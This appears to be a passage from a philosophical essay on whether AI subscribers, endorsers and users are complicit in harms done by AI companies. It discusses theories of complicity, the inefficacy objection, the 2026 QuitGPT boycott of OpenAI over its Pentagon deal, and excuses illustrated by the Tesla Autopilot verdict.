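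The chatbot subscriber is less closely connected to the wrong than the shopper is. The shopper pays for a shirt made through injustice to the worker who sewed it, whereas the chatbot can write the subscriber's letter without anyone bombing a building. The subscriber funds a company that does wrong in another part of its business, and the army then makes its own decision before anyone dies. On Lepora and Goodin's questions about the size of a contribution, these intervening decisions make the subscriber's contribution smaller. But the subscriber pays again every month and can cancel at any time, so each renewal after the news of the contract is a fresh decision.

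### Voters and citizens

Like a payment, a vote is one among millions, but it grants power more directly because its whole purpose is to put somebody in office. Kutz's theory applies easily to voting, since people who vote for a party usually intend to join others in electing it. It is less clear what they have elected the party to do. If it promised to attack a neighbouring country, its voters took part in something that included the attack. If it promised better railways and attacked the neighbour a year later, they took part in electing it but did not intend to take part in a war.

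The causal theories disagree about votes for a losing party. The party never gains power, so it cannot commit wrongs in office, and for Gardner its voters have nothing to be accomplices in. Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could expect at the time, so on their view someone who voted for a plainly murderous party that nearly won would have to answer for the risk.

Citizens who voted against a government may also wonder whether they share responsibility for what it does in their name. Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) treats complicity as a constant risk of democratic citizenship. On his view, this risk strengthens the duty to take part in politics, so citizens cannot avoid complicity by not voting.

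Lawford-Smith is more lenient in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She argues that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what their states do, and that the people who work in public services are implicated instead. She asks whether the state is an agent that can act and be culpable, and whether ordinary citizens are members of it, as employees are of a firm. She takes a similar view of consumers, who, like citizens, lack the organisation to control what they do together.

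Taxes pay for the army's missiles more directly than a chatbot subscription does, yet most people blame taxpayers little. A theory based only on money can't explain this, but Lepora and Goodin's requirement that a contribution be voluntary can, because people who refuse to pay taxes may go to prison. Subscribers don't have this excuse, since they can cancel without being punished.

Even if citizens are not complicit, they may have reason to act. *How Reasons Make Law* considers the objection that Americans have a special reason to protest when the United States does wrong, because it acts in their name. It answers that the wrong itself gives everybody a reason, which may require Americans to protest and people elsewhere to do something else. The same could be true of the company. Customers and non-customers have the same reason to oppose what it does for the army, but only customers can threaten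 to leave.

### Duties without blame

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Iris Marion Young developed an alternative to asking who is to blame. Her main concern was structural injustice, which arises when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules and the overall result leaves others badly exposed to poverty or domination. Looking for a culprit would miss the problem when, for example, a landlord, a bank and a planning office each behave normally but a low-paid mother can't find a home she can afford.

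Young argued, in what she called the social connection model, that people who help sustain an unjust structure through their ordinary actions share a responsibility to change it, and can meet it only by acting with others. She distinguished this responsibility from guilt. Stanbury and colleagues describe the resulting duty as a duty to fix a situation one did not cause. How much each person should do depends on how much power they have over the structure, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act.

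Asking shoppers to support a campaign for factory inspections suits their situation better than calling them accomplices. Accusing someone of sharing in a crime because they bought a shirt tends to make them defensive, and the accusation may be false. Asking for their support does not require proof of what difference the purchase made.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, objected that Young lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to help change things this year and does nothing, by next year they have failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why nobody should blame them. The objection seems right, but it is compatible with most of Young's view. It means only that people can be blamed later for ignoring the duty, even if they were not to blame for buying the shirt.

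Young did not mean her model to replace blame for identifiable wrongdoers, who here include the officers who ordered the strike and the managers who kept supplying the army. The model applies more naturally to background conditions, such as weak rules about what companies may sell to armies. On this view, the subscriber would have some duty to support better rules, perhaps along with other customers, whether or not the monthly fee made the subscriber an accomplice. The duty comes from the connection and not from trust, so a subscriber who distrusts the company has it too.

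### Responsibility for endorsing

Unlike customers, endorsers lend credibility, and sometimes they also share the purpose. Suppose three people praise the AI company in public. A subscriber tells friends that the chatbot writes good letters, the promoter says the same to a large audience for a fee, and a commentator praises the army contract and hopes for more.

On Kutz's theory, each person's accountability depends on what they intend to take part in. The subscriber only wants to do the friends a favour. The promoter intends to help the company sell its product. Whether this counts as taking part in its military work depends on where one draws the boundary of the enterprise, which was also the difficulty with Baier's advice. The commentator most clearly intends to take part. As Lawford-Smith reads Kutz, a person can participate expressively as well as causally, so the commentator might be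 accountable even if the praise persuaded nobody.

Gardner would require the praise to have some effect, such as encouraging the company's managers to keep working with the army or bringing in customers whose fees help the company to do so. A commentator with no readers has only tried to help. The promoter could therefore be an accomplice while the commentator is not, even though the commentator's attitude is much worse. Gardner's view still allows us to condemn the commentator for trying to help, or simply for cheering on the killing of civilians, without calling it complicity.

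Lepora and Goodin would also require at least a possible contribution, but they then count the supporter's attitude as well. Their account of Rwanda shows that support can consist largely of words and recognition. It describes radio journalists who approved of the militias' plans and shaped their broadcasts to help. Lepora and Goodin call these journalists co-operators, which makes them joint principals and not just accomplices. The aid organisations had no such sympathies, but they gave the militia leaders standing in the camps by dealing with them. Timing also matters, because praising a strike that has already happened cannot help to cause it but may make the next one easier.

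Mellema, as described in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, counts condoning a harm as a form of complicity in its own right, alongside enabling and facilitating it. To condone a harm is to endorse it, openly or by implication. The commentator does this openly. The subscriber who praises the letters endorses the strikes only if staying silent about them implies that they don't matter. Among friends who don't know about the army contract, the silence probably implies nothing. At a meeting about whether the contract is acceptable, saying "but it writes such good letters" would sound like endorsing the whole company.

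An endorser's influence may also affect how much they have to answer for. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the degree of a person's blame from its scope, which is how many of other people's contributions it covers. They argue that scope grows with shared intentions, influence over others and common knowledge, all of which depend partly on luck. Two promoters might say the same words, but one's advertisement happens to spread and helps to bring in a hundred thousand customers while the other's brings in ten. On this view, the first promoter could be to blame for more, but not necessarily to a much higher degree, because a person mostly controls the degree.

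Under Young's model, the promoter would bear more responsibility for the simpler reason that someone many people listen to has more power to change things. The promoter could use that power to ask the company to leave the contract or to press for tighter rules.

Endorsers have one advantage over customers, which is that they can state their reasons, while a purchase alone doesn't show the buyer's. The subscriber could tell friends that the chatbot writes good letters and that the company also helps an army that bombs civilians. This would make clear that the subscriber does not share the army's purpose, and some friends might choose another chatbot. If any friends signed up anyway, the subscriber would still have helped the company find customers, and would have to explain why the letters justified that help.

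## Whether one user among millions makes a difference

If the chatbot subscriber had cancelled on the day the army contract made the news, the company would have lost $20 a month, and the army would almost certainly still have bombed the building. The subscriber, like each of the company's millions of other customers, can therefore say that their own payments made no difference, and that nobody is responsible for something they could not have changed.

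Philosophers have discussed this defence mostly in connection with climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and found none that he could defend. His best-known example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He thinks the drive isn't wrong, because the floods and droughts will be just as bad if the driver stays at home. But he allows that staying at home would be morally better, that publicly condemning wasteful driving may be justified, and that people who do it regularly should perhaps feel ashamed. On this view, a subscriber who keeps paying breaks no obligation, though those who cancel may deserve praise.

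### Harms too small to notice

*Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) quotes a passage from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about imaginary torturers who could use the same defence. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on a different victim. Now each presses a button that slightly turns up the machines attached to all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

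Hardly anyone would accept that the torturers stopped doing wrong when they changed their method, but this follows if an act is harmless whenever nobody can notice its effect. One explanation of why they still act wrongly is that harms can be real without being noticeable, so each torturer does a tiny harm to each of a thousand people, and these add up to as much harm as before. Another is that the wrong lies in what they do together.

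*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) describes another of Parfit's cases, which suggests that what people do together can't be the whole explanation. A thousand people are about to suffer eight hours of pain from natural causes, as bad as the pain from 999 of the tiny shocks. One person presses a button that gives each of them a single tiny shock on top of that pain. The victims feel exactly what they would have felt if this person had joined 999 other torturers, and it is hard to believe that acting alone makes the act innocent.

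Unlike pressing a button, which adds a little current, a subscriber's monthly payment doesn't make an airstrike slightly more deadly. The army either attacks the building or it doesn't, and one payment is very unlikely to affect which it does.

### Buying one chicken

A small chance of a large effect can still matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, makes this argument about supermarket chickens, assuming that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher doesn't order another chicken every time he sells one. But if he orders a crate of 25 after every 25 sales, each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of a purchase is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The result is the same for any crate size T, because 1/T × T is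 always one.

Kagan then corrects a simplification in this story. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens in a day, any of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by buying something else. If it sells 67, no customer could have, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after selling 66. So the day's total matters, not who buys the fiftieth chicken. Customers don't know the total, so each still has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when it is an exact multiple of 25.

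Kagan thinks the torturers' case works the same way. Suppose someone asks a victim "are you in pain?" after each of a thousand tiny increases in the current. The answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it has to change at some point, and the increase that changes it makes a difference the victim can notice. If this is right, harms that people cause together always involve thresholds, and each person has some chance of pushing the total over a threshold.

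Kagan accepts an exception to the argument. If a customer somehow knows that the shop will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, buying one more has no effect on the order, so the argument gives no reason not to buy it.

### A contract and four million cancellations

Suppose the AI company would drop its army contract after a certain number of cancellations, and that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4 million. If 1.2 million other people cancel, the subscriber's cancellation makes the company drop the contract only if the number is exactly 1,200,001. The chance of that is 1 in 4 million, and it is the same for any other number of cancellations by other people below 4 million.

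Whether this chance is too small to matter depends on the stakes. If ending the contract would save 400 civilians, cancelling saves one ten-thousandth of a life in expectation (400 ÷ 4,000,000). Most people would think it wrong to expose a stranger to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for slightly better letters. If a rival would take over the contract and cause nine-tenths of the same deaths, the expected saving falls to one hundred-thousandth of a life.

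These results depend on the subscriber knowing very little. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that customers often know enough to rule out anything like Kagan's estimate. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. His neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But a purchase makes a difference only if it brings sales to exactly 18,001, which is extremely unlikely, so buying one shirt has practically no expected effect.

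Budolfson thinks the meat trade is similar. Some meat goes out of date at every stage between the farm and the shop, and this slack absorbs small changes in what customers buy. Ranchers also pay more attention to the cost of feed and how many cattle their land can support than to small changes in price. The slack doesn't have to be large, as long as it is reliably there. Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's, has replied that such objections don't undermine it.

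The table shows how the subscriber's chance changes with what they know. In the last two rows, the number of other people who cancel follows a bell curve centered on 1 million and falls between 900,000 and 1.1 million about two-thirds of the time.

| What the subscriber knows | Chance that one cancellation decides |
|---|---|
| The deciding number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4 million. | 1 in 4 million |
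| The same, but 2 million people have already cancelled and the company has kept the contract. | 1 in 2 million |
| There is only a 1 per cent chance that cancellations could move the company at all. If they could, any number from 1 to 4 million is equally likely. | 1 in 400 million |
| The deciding number is 1.1 million, and about 1 million others will cancel. | about 1 in 410,000 |
| The deciding number is 2 million, and about 1 million others will cancel. | about 1 in a billion billion billion |

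Slack makes one cancellation pointless only when the subscriber has good reason to think that the total will fall well short of the deciding number or has already passed it. If the total is likely to come close, one cancellation is much more likely to matter than it would be if the subscriber knew nothing about the total. People therefore have more reason to join a boycott that is near success, though outsiders can seldom tell how near it is.

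Budolfson thinks the objection is also a problem for the idea that customers are complicit because they support bad companies with their money. If buying a chicken doesn't affect the farm's revenue, it doesn't benefit the farm. This is less convincing for a subscription, because the company receives the $20 directly and loses it if the subscriber cancels. But the company can lose that $20 without changing its decision about the army.

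The objection has the strange consequence that meat producers could make their customers innocent by behaving worse. As Budolfson points out, they could raise and waste even more animals to make sure that no single customer had any effect. Similarly, an AI company could excuse its subscribers by keeping enough cash to ignore them.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that a person can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Many people vote in large elections because they think their vote helps their candidate, even though they don't think the result will depend on it. Nefsky thinks they are right, but that some contributions are superfluous.

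Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions that distinguish the two. An act can help to bring about an outcome only if, at the time of acting:

- the outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way;
- it might happen, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker gives the example of passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship with buckets. Normally each of them can help. But suppose the ship has pumps that never fail and will start automatically just before it is too late. The passengers may still be the ones who keep the ship afloat, but it would have stayed afloat without them, so their scooping is superfluous.

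An AI company's investors might be like these pumps. Bowman argues in *Against Vibes Part 2* that paying for a subscription does not support the AI industry's power, because the industry runs on investors' money and debt. According to Bowman, a boycott by everyone on earth would leave the industry as powerful as it is now and might even save it money, since most subscriptions seem to cost more than they bring in.

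A boycott by everyone on earth would surely make a difference, because investors put money into AI companies partly because they expect people to pay for the products. Bowman admits that records of use may encourage investment, and thinks that people also give the industry power by using its products uncritically. So subscriptions can help the company, but it is less clear that they help its military work. The company might keep the army contract with half as many subscribers. It might even value the contract more, because it would rely more on the government's steady payments as it lost customers.

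Nefsky also thinks the duty is imperfect, which means that people have to refrain enough of the time but not on every occasion. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares two drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. One drive by each could cause the same emissions and give the same pleasure. If expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, and if it doesn't, Lavish can drive every Sunday. If the duty is imperfect, we can say that Green does enough over the year and Lavish does not.

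Chatbot users differ in the same way. One person might pay for a month to write job applications, while another subscribes to three companies' chatbots all year and barely uses two of them. Each subscription has the same monthly fee, but the second person could easily do more to avoid supporting military work they object to.

Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by its own standards. Nefsky objects that expected value sometimes gives people a reason so weak that a little convenience outweighs it, and Asker thinks the reason to help can be just as weak. Fanciullo also criticises the account in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. They have a point, because someone who is certain that nothing will change may wonder why they should give up anything to help. But cancelling a subscription is often a small sacrifice, so even a weak reason may be enough.

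### One part in 208 million

A single subscriber contributes very little of OpenAI's revenue. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in December. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays $240 a year, or about one 208-millionth of that total.

Giving the subscriber one 208-millionth of the responsibility for whatever the company does would be a mistake. To object to dividing results equally, Kagan describes a case in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives, so any one of them could justify helping the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, even though the group didn't need the help. Blame doesn't divide neatly either, since Stringer and Omar, in Blomberg's example, can each be fully to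 blame for the same killing.

The share of revenue is also a poor measure of the chance of changing the company's decision. In the first row of the table, this chance is 52 times larger than the revenue share, because the company might give in long before it ran out of money, out of concern for its reputation or about staff who agree with the protesters. A subscriber's share of revenue also leaves out what they bring in by recommending the product. With the subscriber's ten friends, the 11 subscriptions come to $2,640 a year, or about one part in 19 million of revenue.

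### What QuitGPT counted

In 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to leave ChatGPT. It began on social media in early February, according to Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026). The campaign objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump. It also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened job applicants' résumés with a tool that used an OpenAI model. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* suggests this connection may be weak.

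The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, talks between the government and Anthropic had broken down because Anthropic would not give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. In *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, Farrant quotes QuitGPT's claim that OpenAI's deal allowed "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department had shown "a deep respect for safety" and wanted the best possible outcome. To judge between them, a subscriber would need to know which uses the contract forbids and who can stop those uses, which a general assurance about safety doesn't explain.

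Subscribers are connected to the conduct behind these complaints in different ways. The Brockmans made the donations themselves, so a subscriber contributed only by helping to make the couple rich. OpenAI made the Pentagon deal, but when the protests began, people were objecting mainly to what the models might do. An AI-written entry in an OECD database, *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal*, classed the deal as a hazard because nobody had yet reported any harm from it. The subscriber in the invented case knows about earlier wrongful strikes, so they are more to blame than someone who was using ChatGPT that March.

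The campaign's figures rose fast, but they counted different things. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) reports that 700,000 users pledged to cancel in February. The 1.5 million in Farrant's report included people who had cancelled, shared a message about the boycott or signed up on the website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a later total of 2.5 million, which again combined cancelling, pledging and sharing. By April, The New Arab was reporting more than four million signatures on a petition. But Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* describes the four million as people who had taken some action, a number the campaign based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data.

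It is therefore hard to say how many people stopped paying. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports the campaign's claim that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. If each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost $360 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of its revenue at the November rate. The full 2.5 million were less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

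The evidence of an effect is also mixed. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295 per cent more often than usual. We can't tell from that percentage how many people left, and a QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab that it was impossible to say exactly whether the campaign had played a part. People might have left because of the news alone. The Live in the Future blog post *2.5 Million People Boycotted ChatGPT. It Didn't Save a Single Job* adds that downloads fell by 13 per cent. The campaign also estimated that it had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI was private at the time, so there was no share price to check this against.

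Anthropic gained from the dispute. MediaPost reports that the Claude app rose to first place in Apple's App Store, from 131st at the end of January. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract the previous July, so people who switched to Claude were rewarding it for refusing certain terms, not for avoiding military work altogether. The App Store rankings suggest that an AI company has to take seriously the loss of customers to a rival, but they don't show that OpenAI changed its contract.

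### The arguments for and against quitting

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman supports the QuitGPT boycott. He argues, according to Newser's summary, that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy. His example is Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents refused to use the segregated buses for 381 days from 1955. QuitGPT has one target, and cancelling takes a few seconds. He adds in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion that year and that its market share was collapsing. If so, a boycott might have been closer to working than the company's size suggests.

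The Montgomery boycott was narrow, but more than a year without buses can't have been easy. The boycotters also made up most of the bus company's passengers, and segregation on the buses ended with a court ruling. QuitGPT requires much less sacrifice, which helps it attract supporters but perhaps makes their support less impressive to OpenAI.

Bregman wants users of the free version to leave too, because their conversations "still feed the machine" (quoted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT*, 2026). Bowman, who can use some professional models for free through a university, considers the cost to the industry a small bonus. Either could be right about a particular user, depending on what the company does with the conversations and whether it earns anything from advertising.

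Raffaele Ciriello, in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* (2026), argues that subscriptions will not decide the future of digital society. Ciriello writes that "you cannot simply unsubscribe from techno-fascism" and wants people to reclaim digital infrastructure as a public good. Scott Galloway started a campaign to unsubscribe from several large technology companies, but he told Fortune (2026) that most economic strikes don't work. His website estimated that the campaign had cost the companies about $248 million a year. Fortune had not checked that figure, which would be small for companies of their size.

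Ciriello is probably right that a boycott alone won't give the public control of AI. But political action has the same problem as a boycott, because, as Nefsky notes, one more signature on a petition or one more person at a protest is unlikely to change what a government does. Politics does have an advantage, since a law can bind every company, including the rival that would otherwise take over the army contract. People can cancel a subscription and also campaign for a law, and a boycott may help them find others who want to do both.

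Gary Marcus (2026) calls for something much broader in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He argues that the leading AI laboratories admit their work is dangerous but have no serious plan to reduce the risks, and that the US government is too close to them to act. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but worries about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on critical infrastructure. He believes current systems are too unreliable to deserve the power people are giving them. He regards the boycott as a last resort and would end it once the laboratories had fixed this problem. He responds to the objection that China would carry on regardless by proposing a deal with China.

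Marcus's boycott is broad and difficult. People would have to stop using a whole kind of product, and presumably far more of them would have to join before the industry gave way. But it fits his complaint, because if every large company has the same fault, switching companies won't fix it. QuitGPT has a better chance of achieving something smaller, such as getting one company to reconsider the terms of a contract.

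### The restaurant and the donation

People were arguing online about whether to use chatbots well before QuitGPT. One of them imagined that the best restaurant in town belongs to a man who killed your family and got away with it. Most people would refuse to eat there even if their meals made no difference to anyone. Somebody objected that the AI companies were reckless, not malicious. The reply was that most people would also avoid the restaurant if the owner had killed the family recklessly.

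The example shows that people can have good reasons to refuse a service even when refusing has no useful effect. But the diner's reason is largely loyalty to the dead, whereas most subscribers have no personal connection to the people an army bombs. A subscriber whose relatives live in the target area might feel the same way as the diner. Others may not want to deal with the company, which explains why they would cancel but doesn't show that everyone else must cancel too.

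Another participant in these debates thought that donating to reduce the risks of AI would do far more good than giving up a chatbot. This suggests that the subscriber could keep paying and make up for it with a donation. In the invented example, cancelling saved 0.0001 of a life. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a $240 donation saves 0.048 of a life, 480 times as much as cancelling.

The donation does more good, but it isn't a reason to keep the subscription. The subscriber could cancel, donate the $240 they saved, and use another chatbot for the letters. The donation is a reason to keep it only if cancelling would lead them to give less, for example because they earn more with this chatbot than with any other.

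It also matters what the donation pays for. Money for malaria nets saves lives, but it doesn't make anyone safer from the army. A donation to a group that campaigns for stricter limits on military AI might reduce the harm the subscriber is helping to cause. Even then, the monthly payments would still support the company, and the people in the target area never agreed to the exchange.

### What can be said against the subscriber

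The subscriber's payments count as a grant of power, but their link to the strike is weak. The chance that cancelling would end the contract is tiny and hard to estimate, a rival might take over the work, and losing customers could make the company more eager to keep the army as a customer. Kutz's theory, in which the size of a contribution doesn't matter, doesn't apply to someone who never intended to take part in military work. The subscriber therefore deserves very little blame for the deaths, and perhaps none.

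The subscriber may still have a reason to leave. A small chance of preventing serious harm can outweigh a minor inconvenience, and switching is usually a minor inconvenience unless the subscriber has no good alternative. The subscriber could reasonably finish a piece of work before leaving, or stay for a while to see whether customer complaints have any effect. Renewing every month for years without thinking about the army contract is harder to justify.

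A campaign gives the subscriber more reason to act. Consumers lacked the means of deciding things together that Lawford-Smith thought a responsible group needs, and a boycott gives them at least a rudimentary one. Its organizers can publish what the company would have to change and how many people have left, so that each person has some idea whether joining is worthwhile. A boycott also makes the reason for leaving clear, whereas if someone cancels without saying why, the company may think they found the chatbot too expensive.

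A subscriber who recommended the chatbot to ten friends can cancel and also tell them about the army contract in one message. If five of them leave too, the company loses six subscriptions instead of one.

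## What excuses the person who trusted, and what that person still owes

The chatbot subscriber knew about the army contract, could have switched to another company and was free to cancel in any month. Many people who give others power know less or have less choice. They may have an excuse, which reduces or removes blame for an act without showing that the act was right.

### Not knowing

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. A drunk driver may not see a cyclist in time, but he chose to drink before driving, so we trace the blame back to that choice. We can treat the user in the builder's case the same way if he clicked past a large-print warning on the set-up screen that the agent could write to anybody. But if the warning was on page 30 of the terms and conditions, where hardly anyone would have found it, missing it was not careless.

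How much someone should find out depends on how easily they can do so and what could go wrong. A person who asks an agent to book a restaurant table does not need to look into the agent's history. An accountant who connects an agent to clients' tax records should at least search for reports of leaks, especially since the clients may not know there is anything to search for.

A customer who mutes every story about the army contract, for fear of having to cancel, can hardly plead ignorance later. Most customers are less calculating, and vaguely suspect that something may be wrong but never look into it. They are still partly to blame, though less than someone who knows the facts.

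### Being deceived

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was using Autopilot on an unsuitable road, had pressed the accelerator to go well above the 45 mph limit, and had repeatedly set off the system's inattention warnings.

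Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025) reports an expert witness's view that the company's messaging gave drivers a false sense of security. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. A judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* reports that in September 2026 the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* reports that in November Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash.

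Deception excuses a trustor only as long as a reasonable person in the same position would still believe it. If Tesla's publicity led McGee to think the car would brake for obstacles, Tesla wronged him, and the deception excuses some of his reliance on the car. But it doesn't excuse speeding, and the car's own warnings gave him a reason to doubt the publicity.

A person who trusts carelessly may also have a weaker complaint than a bystander does. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver who bore 67 per cent of the fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had not relied on Autopilot, so McGee's carelessness did not defeat their claim.

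People can also feel betrayed when nobody has deceived them. The essay *Should we trust in trust* describes a mother who asks a babysitter to put the children to sleep at nine. She means that they should be in bed and stay there, but the sitter thinks she means to start an hour of drinks and stories. The essay suggests that people who trust may have some responsibility for forming fair expectations. Similarly, a user who asked an agent only to "get my money back" may never have said what was off limits. But that omission counts less against the user if the company advertised the agent as one that understands ordinary requests.

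### Having no alternative

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risks, which people take by making decisions, from dangers, which come from outside. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with sixteenth-century ships. A sailor who knew about pirates and chose to cross the Atlantic took a risk, while a slave forced to sail on the same ship was in danger. Similarly, an organisation takes a risk when it decides to use AI, but the AI's mistakes are a danger to the people whose cases it helps to decide.

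A patient whose only available hospital uses a diagnostic AI has an almost complete excuse for trusting it. The hospital gave the system its power, and the patient could have withheld only their own case, which would have meant going without treatment.

In other cases, "I had no alternative" means that the alternatives were less convenient. In Luhmann's example, once people can easily get umbrellas, anyone who leaves home without one takes the risk of getting wet. Similarly, once there are several adequate chatbots, staying with one is a decision. People can also leave themselves without alternatives, for example by relying on an agent for years without keeping their own records.

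This excuse also covers only what the person had no choice about. The accountant whose clients insist on the agent still decides which files it can open and whether to recommend it to colleagues.

### Pressure from an employer or the state

The worse the harm, the more pressure it takes to excuse going along with it. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to see patients in the order that an AI system ranks them, and a nurse who refuses may lose their job. That threat excuses the nurse for following a ranking that sometimes keeps people with sprained ankles waiting too long, but not for following one that puts a man tenth when he is plainly having a heart attack.

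People who are pressured to use a system are usually still free to complain about it. The nurse can write down each bad ranking and send the list to a manager, who then has to answer for continuing the policy. If the hospital punishes nurses who complain, we can expect less of the nurses and should blame the managers more.

A state can apply more pressure than most employers, because people can't easily leave it. Someone who must use a ministry's AI system to claim a disability benefit isn't to blame for giving it their data. The official who runs the system is also under orders, but chose the job, sees the complaints and can resign. Resigning could be a serious hardship, so it may be too much to ask over a few delayed payments. An official who knows that the system is cutting off people who need the money for food has much less excuse for staying silent.

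### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

People often assume that either the user or the company is to blame, but not both. Tesla relied on something like this assumption when it argued that McGee deserved sole blame, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Other carmakers watched the case closely and, according to Fortune (2025), feared that juries would blame them even when drivers acted recklessly.

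Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Suppose two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. The presence of another killer is no excuse and doesn't reduce either assassin's guilt, so each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is *solely* responsible.

Responsibility is harder to judge when neither person's act would have been enough to cause the harm alone. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up, skids and crashes. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, Carol and Dan each did less than someone who causes a crash alone. If it means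 making a difference, each did as much, because removing either the software or the tyres would have prevented the crash.

But even if Dan is less responsible than a lone culprit, that is because of how his act led to the harm, not because Carol is also guilty. Suppose a homeowner carelessly leaves an open can of petrol beside the fence. The homeowner is less responsible for the fire if a passing arsonist lights the petrol than if the homeowner lights it. The same is true if lightning sets it alight, though lightning can't be guilty of anything.

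Compensation is different, because the victim's loss is limited and whatever one person pays, the others don't have to. The jury's shares, 67 per cent for McGee and 33 per cent for Tesla, add up to 100 because they divide that loss. Although McGee's share was larger, the verdict still required Tesla to pay about $42.6 million in compensation. It also required Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's own conduct rather than cover a loss.

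People don't always follow this logic when they assign blame. In the experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants blamed a careless user less when the story also mentioned a careless developer. If the public thinks this way, companies may benefit from blaming users, even though the users' carelessness doesn't excuse the companies.

### The political case against blaming users

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that criticising people's personal use of AI protects companies and governments. News reports say how much energy a single query uses, and researchers have calculated the cost of saying thank you to a chatbot, while companies keep building larger models. OpenAI leaves fact-checking to ChatGPT's users, with a small notice telling them to check important information. But Maitra and colleagues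 cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45 per cent of the time, and the assistants' confident tone makes such mistakes harder to suspect.

They also quote Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool." This reverses the usual roles, making the company the trustor and its customers the trustees. If something then goes wrong, the customers appear to have let the company down.

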